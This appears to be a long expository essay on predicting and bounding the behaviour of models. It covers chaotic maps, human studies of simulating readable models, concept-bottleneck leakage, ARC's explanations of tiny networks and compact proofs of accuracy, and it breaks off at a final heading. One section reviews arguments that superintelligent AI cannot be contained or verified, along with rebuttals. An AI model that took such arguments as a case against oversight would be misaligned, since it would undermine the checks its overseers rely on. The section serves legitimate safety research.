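The logistic map, which replaces a number x with 4x(1 − x), illustrates the gap between prediction and bounds. If x is between 0 and 1, then x(1 − x) is never negative and reaches its maximum of 1/4 when x is 1/2, so the next value is also between 0 and 1. The same argument applies to every later value, so the bound holds forever.

Forecasts fail quickly. If x = sin²θ, the next value is 4x(1 − x) = 4 sin²θ cos²θ = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. After 33 steps, an error has grown by a factor of 2^33, or about 8.6 billion. By then, two starting values that differ by 10^−10 will typically have led to unrelated values. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead would need the starting value to about 300 decimal places.

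The cause is that the forecaster doesn't know the starting value precisely enough. It is not irreducibility, because an exact formula, sin²(2ⁿθ), gives the value after n steps. Long-run averages are still easy to estimate. For almost every starting value, about 20% of the later values are above 0.9.

The bound is informative, because a small change to the rule can remove it. If the 4 in the rule becomes 4.1, a value that starts at 0.5 goes to 1.025, then to about −0.11, and then falls without limit. An engineer who needed a pump setting to stay between 0 and 1 could accept the first rule and reject the second without forecasting the individual values.

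### Complexity from the surroundings

Herbert Simon's *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1969) describes an ant walking across a beach. The ant's path winds and doubles back, and would be hard to describe. Simon argued that the ant is simple and that most of the path's complexity comes from the beach. He thought the same might be true of people.

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg made a similar point with imaginary machines in *Vehicles* (1984). One design has two light sensors at the front, each wired to the motor of one wheel. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, a lamp on the right speeds up the right wheel, and the vehicle turns left, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the vehicle turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Someone who saw only the movements might call the first version timid and the second aggressive, and would probably assume that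 the mechanism was much more complex than it is.

Someone who knows the wiring can predict which way the vehicle will turn for any pair of sensor readings. To predict where it will be in an hour, they would also need to know where the lamps are. Some bounds hold wherever the lamps are. If the wheels can't move the vehicle faster than 10 centimetres per second, it will be within 6 metres of its starting point after a minute. But proving that it will never hit a wall requires a description of the room. Simon's and Braitenberg's examples therefore support Dalrymple and colleagues' demand for a world model, but hardly affect bounds on a system's own output.

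### Complexity from the task

People who worry about neural networks sometimes call them "giant inscrutable matrices" and want to build AI from something else. In a 2023 debate about the phrase, some AI safety researchers argued that the matrices were not the main problem. They reasoned that a language model learns from text about almost everything, so any system that predicted text equally well would also have to represent almost everything and would be about as hard to read. XCON fits this argument, because it needed thousands of readable rules just to configure DEC's computers.

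Others replied that neural networks add difficulties of their own. In *superposition*, for example, a single unit helps represent several unrelated things. ARC's 432-parameter network is good evidence for this reply, because it is puzzling even though its task is only to find the second-largest of ten numbers.

Some critics also imagined a hand-written program that had a chatbot's abilities but kept chess, algebra and facts about animals in separate, labelled sections. It would be enormous, but people could look up the section they wanted and change it. Defenders of neural networks doubted that anyone could find such a program. They pointed out that a ReLU network can always be converted into a decision tree with the same outputs, but the tree may be astronomically large, and searching for it directly might never succeed.

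This dispute is hard to settle because nobody has built a readable system with a language model's abilities. The demands of the task probably explain why such a system would have to be large, but not why the parts of a small network mean nothing to a reader.

### From the theorems to AI

Some researchers have used these theorems to argue that nobody can make advanced AI safe. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) describes a program that first runs an arbitrary program T and then harms people. The combined program does harm if and only if T halts, so a perfect test for harm would solve the halting problem. The paper assumes that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program, with the state of the world as input, and concludes that containing it is impossible.

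*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, objects that the theorem is about all programs, while engineers need to check only the one they built. No method can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can also choose a design that is easy to check and that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

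Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated part of this, writing that verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, and that problems such as epidemics and climate change don't allow those restrictions. CSER answered that a system could surpass people at every task they routinely face without running arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any computation, but we don't conclude that people are unpredictable in principle.

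CSER has the better argument, although the restriction would limit systems such as Voyager, which relied on running programs it had written itself. Alfonseca and colleagues also use a very strict definition of containment, which requires a controller to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one. Their theorem doesn't rule out a cautious controller that stops anything it can't prove harmless. Such a controller might stop so much that the AI would be useless, but computability theory doesn't establish whether it would.

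Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove the narrower result that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI under their definitions. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

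In the simplest version of the proof, a program queries the system A on whether the program itself always halts. If A outputs yes, the program loops forever, and otherwise it stops. A safe system can't output yes, because that would be false. The program therefore stops, and anyone who trusts A can prove that it does, so people can solve a problem that A can't.

The proof is valid, but under its definition one unsolved problem disqualifies a system as an AGI, and the problem used in the proof is a program built around the system's own answers. A system could fail on that problem and still do everything people want from it. Panigrahy and Sharan themselves say looser definitions of safety and trust may be enough in practice.

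*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes the more sweeping claim that any AI powerful enough for general intelligence will behave in irreducible and unpredictable ways. Even if some questions about such a system are undecidable, others may be easy. For example, Rule 110 can carry out any computation, yet a 0 between two 0s always stays 0 at the next step.

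*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) accepts that no method can check arbitrary AI systems. It proposes building AI from parts with proven properties and requiring that it always halt. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains that a feed-forward network with L-bit inputs always halts, so someone could in principle check all 2^L inputs. A language model that runs until it produces an end marker might never stop, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent that calls the model repeatedly needs its own limit.

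These limits make the question decidable, but not necessarily practical to answer. If each of the five inputs to an ACAS Xu network has 32 bits, there are about 10^48 possible combinations. A time limit also rules out some long tasks. Melo and colleagues suggest checking each output as it appears, instead of searching through the possible inputs, and replacing any unacceptable output with a safe default. This guarantees that every output passes the check, but it slows the system down and may make it less accurate. Someone also has to write a check that captures what people want.

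To make a system's behaviour predictable, we need to limit its inputs as well as require it to halt. Consider a program that reads a whole number n, runs Antihydra for n steps, and outputs "harm" if Antihydra has halted by then and "safe" if not. The program halts on every input, but nobody knows whether it ever outputs "harm", because nobody knows whether Antihydra halts. If n can be at most a million, running Antihydra for a million steps settles the question.

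## Whether people who read a model can predict it

Antihydra is hard to predict because nobody can work out where its rules lead. Most readable models are far easier to predict, since each output takes only a few comparisons or sums, but people still get many of the outputs wrong.

### Apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) describe four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some used a model with two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area), and others used one with eight. Within each group, some people could see the weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and the rest saw only the predictions. The two models gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour came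 from the way the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After ten practice apartments, they guessed what the model would predict for twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the weights of the two-input model guessed its predictions best. People who saw all eight weights did worst, even compared with those who saw no weights.

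The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the weights gave estimates closer to this bad prediction than participants who couldn't. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's predictions instead of adjusting them. But those with the small transparent model followed it no more closely than those with the large opaque one.

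A second experiment, with 750 people and prices a tenth as high, gave much the same results. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and seeing its weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. In a fourth experiment, with 800 people, they warned some participants that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people worse at correcting mistakes, but the warning essentially eliminated this effect.

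The people who understood the model best were not the best at noticing when it was wrong. People can predict a model's output very well and still fail to notice when that output is wrong about the world.

### More steps, more mistakes

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested prediction more directly. They recruited 1,000 people and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had made a full effort. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression and a very small neural network, each with two to five inputs and a yes-or-no output. For the regression and the network, a worksheet set out every multiplication and sum. Participants then had to give the new output after a small change to one input.

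| Model | Original input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

These scores are low for exercises that need only arithmetic and patience. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs to get each answer. In their example tree, an input passing through five levels took 17 operations and one passing through ten took 32, or three more per level. People took longer as the count rose, and for trees they also made more mistakes. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the other two models, perhaps because their counts varied less. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than about 100 operations, and some spent over half an hour on a single network.

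A more recent experiment used smaller models. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, asked 340 people to predict how a neural network would classify wines and mushrooms. As a guide, participants got a tree with two or three levels, a list of three or six weights, or a mixture of the two. The guide matched the network in 90% of cases, so someone who followed it perfectly would score 90%.

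People scored 79% on mushrooms and 75% on wines with the tree in view, and 64% on both when the researchers hid it. One student in an earlier round had compared a value with 0.56 when the threshold was 0.72. Weights were easier to remember, and hiding them made no significant difference to scores. Neither format was better overall. On mushrooms, where the relationships were less linear, people did better with the tree in view than with the weights in view. On wines, they did better with the weights from memory than with the tree from memory.

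Even these scores probably overstate how well the general public would do, because another 300 people, nearly half of everyone who tried, failed a comprehension check and did not take part.

### When language models do the reading

Language models can also read a model and answer questions about it. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the printed description of a fitted model and asked what the model would predict, which inputs mattered and how its output would change. GPT-4o passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression and 66% for one kind of tree with at most eight leaves. GPT-5.4, a newer model, also passed 69% for linear regression. Some tests compared the answer with the function that had generated the data, so some failures may reflect a poor fit rather than poor reading.

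Longer calculations were harder here too. In the tests used during development, GPT-4o passed 90% of the time on a basic prediction but only 24% of the time when twelve inputs all contributed. These rates combine results from hundreds of models, including opaque ones. A language model that can run code doesn't need to do this arithmetic itself, so the results are weak evidence of what an AI auditor with ordinary tools could do.

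Language models seem to benefit most from seeing another model's structure when that structure consists of rules. In *VERBA* (2025), GPT-4o described the differences between decision trees better on all three datasets when it could see their splits. Seeing the weights of logistic regressions or neural networks helped only slightly.

### How large is too large?

No experiment found a model size at which people's accuracy suddenly drops. Accuracy falls gradually, so any size limit depends on how many mistakes are acceptable. For example, a reader who gets each comparison right 98% of the time will follow three comparisons without a mistake 94% of the time, ten comparisons 82% of the time, and 33 comparisons (about 100 operations as Slack and colleagues count them) 51% of the time.

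For untrained readers who have the model in front of them, a reasonable limit for a tree is three to five tests per path. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between two levels and three, but readers of Slack and colleagues' trees were already making more errors as paths got longer. For a score, two weights are easy and eight are too many to use at a glance. Rawshan and colleagues found no significant difference between three weights and six, so a limit of about six seems right. Whole-number points should be easier than the decimal weights in these studies, but none of the studies tested that.

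The evidence on rules is more encouraging. Slack and colleagues describe six studies in which Isaac Lage and colleagues tested a total of 900 people on decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules. People took longer to use more complex sets but were not significantly less accurate. Ordered rule lists are probably harder to use, since each rule depends on the ones above it.

All these limits apply to members of the public who use a model quickly. An engineer with a day to spend and a colleague to check the work could handle a much larger model.

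### One case and the worst case

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that predicting a system's decisions is only one of several abilities that make up understanding. Finding a bound is another, and can be much harder or much easier than predicting one case.

As Lipton noted, even a large decision tree can take few steps to use. But finding its largest output may mean reading every leaf, and a balanced tree with ten levels of splits has 1,024 leaves. A large tree may therefore serve a defence lawyer well, since checking a client's risk score takes only one path, but a regulator who wants to know the highest score anyone could get needs every path.

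Simulating a weighted sum and finding its worst case involve the same number of items, and finding the worst case may be easier. People found the eight-input apartment model hard to simulate, but a reader can see that two extra bathrooms add $700,000 to its prediction if nothing else changes. So the models people simulate best are not necessarily the ones they can bound most easily.

None of these experiments asked people to find a worst case. Rawshan and colleagues came closest, by asking participants to change one attribute so that the network's output changed. On wines, people with the tree succeeded 27% of the time and people with the weights 44%. Some of the failures with the tree occurred because it only approximates the network, so a change that crosses the tree's threshold doesn't always change the network's output.

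Singh and colleagues asked language models about extremes. GPT-4o passed 33% of tests on which input value gives the highest prediction, 34% on the lowest and 45% on the range of outputs. It did better on most, but not all, kinds of single prediction, and each of these categories contained only three tests. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that someone who can simulate a model shouldn't assume they know its limits.

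### Names that mislead

A reader can also follow every step correctly and still misunderstand what the steps are about. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his field about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes his complaint that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". A researcher who calls the main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what they needed to show. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implements part of understanding.

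The same test works for bounds. Suppose a hospital program contains the rule "if FRAIL, never discharge today", where FRAIL is 1 if the patient is over 80 and 0 otherwise. Renaming changes the rule to "if G0034 is 1, never discharge today". The program still keeps everyone over 80 overnight. But only the name supported the claim that it never sends a frail patient home, because the rule doesn't apply to a frail 60-year-old, whose G0034 is 0.

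Printed descriptions can mislead in a similar way. Singh and colleagues had coding agents invent models that were both accurate and easy for a language model to read. Some of these models print one slope per input but use a more complicated calculation to make their predictions. Others scored well partly because their descriptions contained the answers to the development tests. A reader of either kind would be studying the description rather than how the model computes its predictions, which is Rudin's objection to explanations added afterwards.

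### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

If a program is written by hand, someone can look up how it computes FRAIL. That is much harder when a neural network learns the named part from data, as in a **concept bottleneck model**. Such a model first scores an input, such as a photograph, on concepts that people have named, then predicts the answer from those scores. If this second step is simple, people should be able to read the reasoning and correct any concept the network got wrong.

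A concept's score can contain more information than its name suggests. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) call this **leakage** in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so training may put information about the spread into the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to grade.

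Training often rewards a model for putting extra information in its concept scores. A common method minimises λ × (concept error) + (answer error), where λ sets the weight on concept error. The extra information can lower the second term while barely raising the first.

Parisini and colleagues demonstrated the effect with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer is yes if either is present. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the score for the first concept is 0.1 when both are absent, 0.4 when only the second is present, and 0.9 whenever the first is present. The score always rounds to the correct yes or no for the first concept. But a final step that answers yes whenever this score is above 0.25 gets every answer right without using the second concept, so correcting the second concept doesn't change the answer.

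Mutual information can measure the leak. I(A; B) is the number of bits that knowing A reveals about B. If the four combinations are equally likely, the true first concept reveals 0.31 bits about the answer. The score reveals all 0.81 bits of the answer, so 0.5 bits have leaked. A concept leaks information about the task when I(score; answer) is greater than I(true concept; answer), according to the definition in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026).

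In Parisini and colleagues' experiment, some leakage appeared when λ was 1. When λ was 0.01, the first concept's scores were more similar to the answer than to the concept.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs on a measure of this excess information, where zero means no leakage. An ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052. A concept embedding model, which represents each concept with several numbers instead of one, scored 0.098, and a probabilistic design scored 0.108. The fourth design, ECBM, scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer from the image, not from its concepts. A low leakage score therefore doesn't prove that people can read a model's reasoning from its concepts. The comparison used one training run per design, so the small gap between the second and third designs may be due to chance.

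The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each concept to yes or no before the final step. Parisini and colleagues write that this rules out leakage if the two parts are also trained separately, and in their example the rounded model's concepts stayed close to the true ones. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that yes-or-no concepts still leak, though less. The two claims may be compatible, because when the parts are trained together, the first can learn to output wrong concept values that carry extra information to the second. A final step trained only on true concepts never learns to use that information.

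Other remedies address the causes that Parisini and colleagues identify, which include missing concepts, too little weight on concept accuracy and a final step of the wrong form. For example, a hospital could add "has spread" to the list of concepts if it also gave the model data that reveal it. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) discusses the information bottleneck, a principle that favours representations containing only what is needed about a concept.

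*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested a new design by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining. The shuffled labels carried no information about the image or the answer, so a model that still predicted well would have to be getting information some other way, which is called leakage. The new design showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one, while an older design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly.

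### Can a misread model be corrected?

People who favour readable models can reply, with good reason, that a misread tree can still be checked and corrected. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make a similar point about their own study. They invented the apartment with three bathrooms by checking the weights for what the model would overvalue. Some participants had the same weights but were busy estimating prices. Finding such an input would have been harder with an opaque model.

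Repairs can also be simple. A designer could cap the bathroom count in the apartment model at one more than the number of bedrooms. Bastani and colleagues made a similar repair to their Pong decision tree, adding a node after a solver found a fault.

This reply works best when the inputs have settled meanings, such as age or floor area, and when someone has the time and a reason to look for faults. It is weaker for concept bottlenecks, because a person can check every weight in the final step and still not know what the concept scores contain. Shuffling the labels can expose a leak, but that requires retraining the model and measuring its accuracy, which tests its behaviour rather than examining its parts.

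## How small a trained network must be before it can be fully explained

Training an ordinary neural network produces only weights, without the human-chosen names that concepts in a concept bottleneck start with, so anyone who wants to explain the network has to work out what each part does. In January 2026 ARC released AlgZoo partly to show how hard this is for tiny networks. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

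### Counting surprises

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. It judges whether an explanation is complete using **surprise accounting**, which counts in bits the coincidences that someone still has to accept. A fact with a 1 in 2^k chance of being true adds k bits, so a fact with a one-half chance adds 1 bit.

Suppose a network answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions correctly. To someone with no explanation, this is as surprising as 1,000 coin flips all landing heads, which is 1,000 bits of surprise. If they find 20 facts about the weights, each of which had a 50% chance of being true, and can deduce all 1,000 answers from them, the total falls to 20 bits. If the facts gave only a rough estimate of the network's accuracy, any remaining surprise at the true accuracy would be added to the total.

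An explanation's total surprise shouldn't fall to zero, because a network that works is not a typical random network. If training was equivalent to picking the best of 2^20 random networks, it used 20 bits of optimisation, which account for 20 bits of surprise. ARC calls an explanation a full understanding if its total surprise is no greater than the optimisation used to select the network.

### Ten parameters

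The smallest network that ARC works through takes two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and has to identify the position of the second-largest, which is the smaller of the two. It has two hidden units, with two weights from the input, four between the units and four to the output.

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes nothing, because ReLU passes positive factors through. ARC uses this freedom to set the two input weights to +1 and −1. The calculation then runs as follows, where every letter other than x stands for a positive quantity:

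1. After the first number, the units hold u = max(0, x₀) and v = max(0, −x₀).
2. After the second number, they hold u′ = max(0, x₁ − au + bv) and v′ = max(0, −x₁ + cu − dv). The weights a and d are at most 1, while b and c are at least 1.
3. The network computes a score for each position and answers with the higher one. The second position's score minus the first's is Δ = Qv′ − Pu′, where P and Q are sums of output weights.

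The answer is correct if Δ is negative when x₁ is larger and positive when x₀ is larger. Working out which units are active gives six regions, each with its own linear formula:

| First number | Second number | Δ | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | Above cx₀ | P(ax₀ − x₁) | Correct |
| Positive | Between ax₀ and cx₀ | (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Almost always correct |
| Positive | Below ax₀ | Q(cx₀ − x₁) | Correct |
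| Negative | Above dx₀ | P(bx₀ − x₁) | Correct |
| Negative | Between bx₀ and dx₀ | (Pb + Qd)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ | Almost always correct |
| Negative | Below bx₀ | Q(dx₀ − x₁) | Correct |

In the first row, x₁ is above cx₀ and c is at least 1, so x₁ is larger than x₀. It is also above ax₀, so Δ is negative, as it should be. The other three "correct" rows work the same way.

Errors can occur only in the two middle regions, which contain the line x₀ = x₁. There the network is exactly right if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal. For a positive x₀, this means the average of a and c, weighted by P and Q, must be 1. Neither a nor c needs to be close to 1. If P equals Q, for example, a = 0.5 and c = 1.5 would work.

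In the trained network, the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11). The network therefore switches its answer at a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, and it is wrong in the two thin wedges between that line and the line of slope 1. The angle of each wedge is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, so the point (x₀, x₁) is equally likely to lie in any direction, and the probability that it falls in one of the wedges is 2 × (1/4,096)/(2π), or 1 in 12,868. ARC measured an error rate of roughly 1 in 13,000. Estimating the error rate this accurately by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

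ARC's tally of the surprises is:

- 10 bits for the signs of the ten weights.
- 4 bits for whether each of a, b, c and d is above or below 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions.
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

The total is 40 bits. It could arguably be 36, because the comparisons in the outer regions repeat the checks on a, b, c and d. In the first row, for example, Pa is smaller than P exactly when a is below 1. ARC considers it plausible that training used about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to push the coefficients close together. This estimate is a judgement, so the claim to full understanding is a little less firm than the measured error rate.

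The analysis also shows how to build a better network. If a, b, c and d all equal 1, the middle regions vanish. With output weights of +1 and −1, Δ is always 2(x₀ − x₁), so the network is never wrong.

### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units and reads three numbers. ARC could no longer be satisfied with checking every region, because each unit can be on or off at each step, giving as many as 2^12, or 4,096, possible patterns. The weights take up only 1,024 bits at 32 bits each, and training can't have used more bits of optimisation than the weights contain. An explanation that used one bit for every pattern could therefore need far more bits than the network itself.

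ARC's researchers instead looked for approximate symmetries, which let one calculation cover several regions. They produced two estimates of the network's 98.5% accuracy, one requiring more computation than the other, and roughly matched sampling's efficiency. A single estimate could be close by luck, so they added noise to the weights many times and averaged the squared error over the altered networks. They think they more or less fully understand the network, though they are less sure than for the smaller one. They also hand-built a version that is right 99.99% of the time.

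### 432 parameters

The network with 16 hidden units that reads ten numbers has 432 parameters and up to 2^160 activation patterns. It is right 95.3% of the time. ARC looked for small groups of units that receive little input from the others, and found that units 2 and 4 keep track of the largest number so far.

Let M be the sum of the two units before a new number x arrives. Unit 2 then becomes M, and unit 4 becomes max(0, x − M). Their new sum is M if x is smaller and x if x is larger. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the pair goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5), (0.5, 0.7) and (1.2, 0), so the sums after each number are 0.5, 1.2 and 1.2. (If every number is negative, the sum stays at zero.)

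Three more units build on this pair. Unit 7 computes how far the newest number falls short of the largest so far. Unit 6 does the same but ignores the number just before the newest, and unit 1 ignores the one before that. These "leave-one-out" maxima are useful for the task because leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the maximum then drops to the second-largest. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 units and is right 99% of the time.

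That handmade network does not explain the trained one. ARC had described five of the trained network's 16 units, and most of the other 11 have dense connections that don't split into small groups. The descriptions are also approximate, and their errors matter more for the more complicated units. ARC therefore couldn't estimate the 95.3% well from what it knew. It expects a good estimate to require combining the analysis of features with the symmetry methods from the smaller networks, mostly by algorithm rather than by hand.

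Readers who commented on ARC's announcement made some progress. One found that the values of units 1, 6, 7 and 8 fit a linear formula in the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest appeared. Another, Keane, found that the network's accuracy rises to 100% if every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that removing almost any unit seriously harms its performance. The network also seemed to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

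Keane then worked out which units tend to be active after the two large numbers arrive. Once the set of active units is fixed, the remaining steps are linear and can be combined into a single matrix for each pair of positions. When the largest number comes first, three directions account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the network's scores.

These descriptions are good, but they come partly from watching the network run. Someone replied asking Keane to deduce the correlations from the weights and use them to estimate the accuracy. Keane posted further analysis but warned that it might not be quite what ARC had asked for. The result about the two largest inputs suggests why estimating the accuracy is hard. The network's mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers, which an account of only the two largest leaves out.

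### Finding the largest of four numbers

Another way to test an explanation is to see whether it shortens a proof of the network's performance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of K numbers. Most of their results are for K = 4 and whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each network has one attention step and no feed-forward step, and its matrices contain 8,320 parameters. They trained 151 networks from different random starting weights (seeds), with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They checked their technique on another 604 networks with other values of K.

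The network gives larger numbers more attention and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so a number 5 higher than another gets almost 500 times as much. The copying step works for all but the smallest numbers.

A **compact proof** uses such an explanation to establish a lower bound on accuracy with much less computation than running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. One runs the network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) input sequences and gives the exact accuracy.

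A second proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers. For example, it covers the sequence 5, 9, 20, 12 by checking sequences made from 20, 12 and 5 and sequences made from 20, 12 and 9. This works because attention takes a weighted average, so a mixture of 5 and 9 can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worse of the two would alone. It is called the "cubic" proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

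The other 100 strategies avoid even these triples. They look at two numbers at a time and assume the worst about the third.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2^25 | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2^21 | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging trick | 2^21 | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running the model on every input, and its bound is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the operations further, by a factor of only 16, lowers the bound by another 25 points. A few sub-cubic variants prove almost nothing, with bounds below 0.001%.

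The averaging trick shows how understanding can tighten a bound without extra computation. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, 10y and −10y + z, where y is 0 or 1 and z is between −1 and 1. The lowest possible score is −1. A proof that minimises the parts separately gets 0 and −11, for a bound of −11, because it lets y be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second. If someone knows that the second part depends mainly on y, they can move its average over z, which is −10y, into the first part. The separate minimums are then 0 and −1, which add up to the true minimum of −1.

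Gross and colleagues also found that proofs of the same length give tighter bounds for networks that match the explanation more closely. The explanation assumes that attention follows a single pattern, in which only the size of a number matters. The more that pattern dominated a network's attention scores, the higher the accuracy the researchers could prove.

### How small errors add up

No trained network matches its explanation exactly, and a proof has to allow for the difference. The attention scores come from multiplying several matrices, and replacing their product with its one main pattern causes only a small error. But simplifying each matrix separately gave a bound on the combined error that was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the proof worthless.

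Suppose an explanation of a network leaves over 10,000 terms, each either +0.001 or −0.001. If their signs are random and independent, the total is typically about 0.1 in size. But a proof has to allow for a total of 10 unless it can rule out that all the terms have the same sign. If the correct answer leads by 1 point without these terms, the network would almost certainly be right, but the proof couldn't establish it.

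Gross and colleagues call this compounding structureless noise, and they suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why the errors cancel. They suggest settling for guarantees about the typical case, which is close to what ARC tries to do with its presumption of independence. (ARC funded the project.)

### Two explanations of one network

Proofs can also expose explanations that look right but are incomplete. A well-known case concerns networks that learn to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing one after another gives a third. The network receives the first two and has to output the third, so there are 120 × 120 = 14,400 possible inputs.

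*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) concluded that such a network turns each rearrangement into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander and colleagues, 2023) recreated the set-up and concluded instead that each unit sorts rearrangements into classes, such as all those that move object 2 to position 4, and helps rule classes out. The philosophical paper *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) uses this pair as its example of two apparently valid explanations that can't both be right.

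Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both accounts had missed. For four objects, the weights contain the corners of a tetrahedron, and rearranging the objects swaps the corners. For five objects, the weights contain five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Because of this symmetry, a network that followed the pattern exactly would favour the right answer by the same margin for every input.

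They turned this into a proof in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Run it once to find the margin by which the right answer wins. The symmetry extends the result to all inputs.
3. For each input, calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference. The real network must be right on all of them.

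The method proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to run every input. The class-based explanation of Stander and colleagues gave a lower bound on accuracy of 0% for every network.

The new explanation also gave 0% for roughly half of the networks. Wu and colleagues examined these and found that many did depart from the pattern. Some lacked part of the structure, and others had a quantity that varied when it should have been constant. The failed proofs therefore revealed a gap in the explanation. However, a failed proof is weaker evidence against an explanation than a successful proof is for it, because whoever wrote the proof may have made larger allowances than necessary.

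Stander and colleagues tested their account by changing parts of the network and watching the effect. Wu and colleagues repeated those tests on a network that the account couldn't fit, and the effects were in the same direction as before. So an experiment may seem to support an explanation even when the explanation is false.

### Modular addition

Clock arithmetic is another common test case. A network receives two numbers from 0 to 58 and has to output the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. Researchers worked out that the network represents numbers as angles, but they could say what its ReLU layer does only by running it on every possible input.

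Yip, Agrawal and colleagues found in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that this layer approximates an integral. Each of its units contributes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve. For input numbers a and b, a possible answer c and a frequency k, the integral is (2/3)cos(k(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The network adds up the results for a handful of frequencies.

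This turns a question about hundreds of units into one about how well rectangles approximate the area under a curve. The curve's slope never exceeds 2, so each rectangle's width limits its error. At one frequency, the average width was 0.054. If the rectangles were evenly spaced, the total error would be at most about 0.17, while the integral reaches 0.67. The uneven spacing loosens the bound, but Yip and colleagues still obtained informative bounds in time proportional to the number of parameters. They found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

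This result may also help explain the failures of Wu and colleagues, who suspect that some of their incomplete networks approximate a sum in much the same way.

### What carries over to larger networks

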